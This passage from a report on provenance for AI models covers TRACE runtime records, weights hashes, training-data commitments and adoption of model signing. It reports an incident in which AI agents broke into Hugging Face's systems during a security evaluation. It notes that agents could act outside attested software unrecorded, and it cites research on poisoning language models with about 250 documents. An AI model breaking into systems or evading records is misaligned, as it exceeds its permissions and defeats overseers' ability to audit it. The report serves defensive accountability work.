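The example TRACE record has no field for a training run, a training dataset, a benchmark or a score. A reader could use the weights hash to check that an agent ran the released model, 7b4e, so TRACE begins roughly where the chain in the running example ends. An evaluation program that worked as an agent could also get a TRACE record, but the score would have to go in another document. The specification was still a preview in June, so its fields may change.

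The weights hash can also be weaker evidence than it looks. The example names one of Anthropic's Claude models, whose weights are not public, so a company that uses the model through an online service can't compute the hash itself and would have to copy it from the provider.

*Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OPAQUE promoted TRACE by citing an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation. OPAQUE's chief executive said TRACE would let people "prove what they actually did". But an agent could act outside the attested software and leave nothing in the list, as with K-Veritas's record of agents.

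A proposal by Sharif covers an earlier stage by including signed statements about training data, as well as about weights, deployed models and individual answers. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit for discussion, and is not a standard.

### Where the chain starts

The first record in a chain has no earlier signed record to support it. In the running example, it is the publisher's signature on the training text, whose hash is 3fa1. A verifier can use the hash to confirm which collection the team trained on, but not to learn where the text came from, whether the publisher obtained it lawfully, or whether it contains the 200 questions.

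Sharif cites research from 2025 in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise language models, regardless of model or dataset size. If somebody planted such documents before the publisher hashed the collection, 3fa1 is the hash of the poisoned version, and every later check succeeds. C2PA credentials can extend the chain a little for images, because a photograph may carry a signature from the camera that took it, but ordinary web text rarely has anything comparable.

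A publisher can hash the licences along with the data, but a court may still have to decide whether the people who granted the licences owned the text. The hash does help settle what was in the collection, because a company that committed to the hash in advance can't later remove a disputed book and present the shorter version as the original.

Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that the trainer commit to the whole training set, so that it can later prove whether a particular text is in the set without revealing anything else. An author could then ask whether the set includes a particular book. But the proof covers only the set that the trainer committed to, so a team that secretly trained on a second set could still answer truthfully about the first. To rule this out, the commitment has to match the inputs in an attested training record.

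A verifier who has only a hash can't search the data for the 200 questions. An attested program could instead search the data and sign the number of matches, much as Laminator attests statistics about a dataset. Like Training Witnesses, the search could miss reworded questions.

The questions may also have entered through a base model. If the signature on that model covers only its files, the chain starts with the base model's hash and contains nothing about its training data.

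### How widely people sign models

Most figures on adoption concern signatures on finished models. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face used the site's older signing feature. Few developers used optional signatures on the Python Package Index either, and many of those signatures were unverifiable, so the index dropped support for them in 2023.

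Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, according to CoSAI, whose guidance an NVIDIA employee helped edit. The signatures use the OpenSSF format, which CoSAI recommends. As of September 2025, the accompanying software could sign models, but support for signed provenance records was still only planned. CoSAI ranks basic signing as the lowest of three maturity levels, below signatures that link a model to the data and models used to build it.

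Tools for linked records are less mature. Spoczynski and colleagues found that SLSA was only beginning to be used in fine-tuning, and they had to write their own C2PA software because existing support for models was poor. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package many times, so the number of users may be far smaller.

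These figures measure how many publishers sign or how often people download a tool, but not how many users check a signature before loading a model. Voluntary signing failed to spread on Hugging Face and the Python Package Index, whereas Maven Central, a large collection of Java software, requires a signature on every package. A leaderboard could similarly reject any score whose evaluation record doesn't contain the hash of the released weights.
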